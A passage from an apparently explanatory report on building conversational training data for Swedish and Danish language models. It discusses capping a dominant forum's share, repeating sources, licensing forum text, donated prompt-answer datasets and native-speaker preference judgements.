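| A quarter of the forum, the rest four times | 0.5 billion | 2.0 billion | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The cap alone reduces the forum's influence but also removes more than half of the conversational text. Repeating the other sources restores the amount of text but not its variety, because the model trains on the same exchanges four times.

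Developers can replace forum text with other conversational text only where enough of it exists. Apart from its two forums, the Nordic Pile has only 2.38 gigabytes of Swedish conversational text. To reduce the forums' share of Swedish conversation to half without shrinking the total, developers would have to train on that text about 14 times. It would be better to take more conversation from the open web, such as the readers' comments in SWEb. In Danish, developers who use only openly licensed text have almost nothing to replace the horse forum with.

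In a practical example, Wettig and colleagues limited a whole format instead of one site. Their best mixture for the two tests combined reduced comment sections and forums from 8.3 to 6.2 percent of the text. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6 to 53.4 percent. They changed the shares of all 24 formats at once, so the result does not show that reducing discussion text caused the gain.

### Licensed and donated conversation

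A developer can also ask sites for permission to use their conversations. The horse forum's text is already available under an open licence, and agreements with several more sites would reduce the dependence on it. The Norwegian agreement on newspapers shows that rights holders can be paid, but similar agreements with forums would have to address the privacy of thousands of users as well as the owner's rights.

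Text that people write specifically for training avoids much of this. Messmer and colleagues used two such collections. The Aya Dataset has about 202,000 human-written pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, an average of about 3,100 per language. OpenAssistant-2 has about 14,000 conversations in 28 languages, partly written by language models. Even if each Aya pair had 200 words, an average language would get about 620,000 words, less than 0.3 percent of the horse forum's text. This is far too little to replace a forum in pretraining, but it could matter in post-training, which needs far fewer examples. Both collections also consist of exchanges with an assistant, so a model can't learn from them how Danes argue with one another.

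### Preferences from native speakers

Native speakers can also help correct a model's manner without supplying a corpus, by judging pairs of answers in their own language for preference tuning. In the human test of fluency by Idahl and colleagues, readers compared two continuations side by side and chose one or declared a tie. The test included 243 Swedish judgements, about a hundredth of the number of pairs in the English toxicity experiment. Readers judged only fluency, but the same procedure could be used to ask them which answer is kinder, or which sounds more like good advice from a Swede.

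Developers could also include contrasts that are rare in English collections, such as those about caseworkers and childcare. Swedes will disagree about some of these pairs, and the volunteers who judge them may be no more typical than forum users. But developers can ask the judges for their age, sex and region and recruit more widely, which is impossible with the anonymous people who wrote an old thread.
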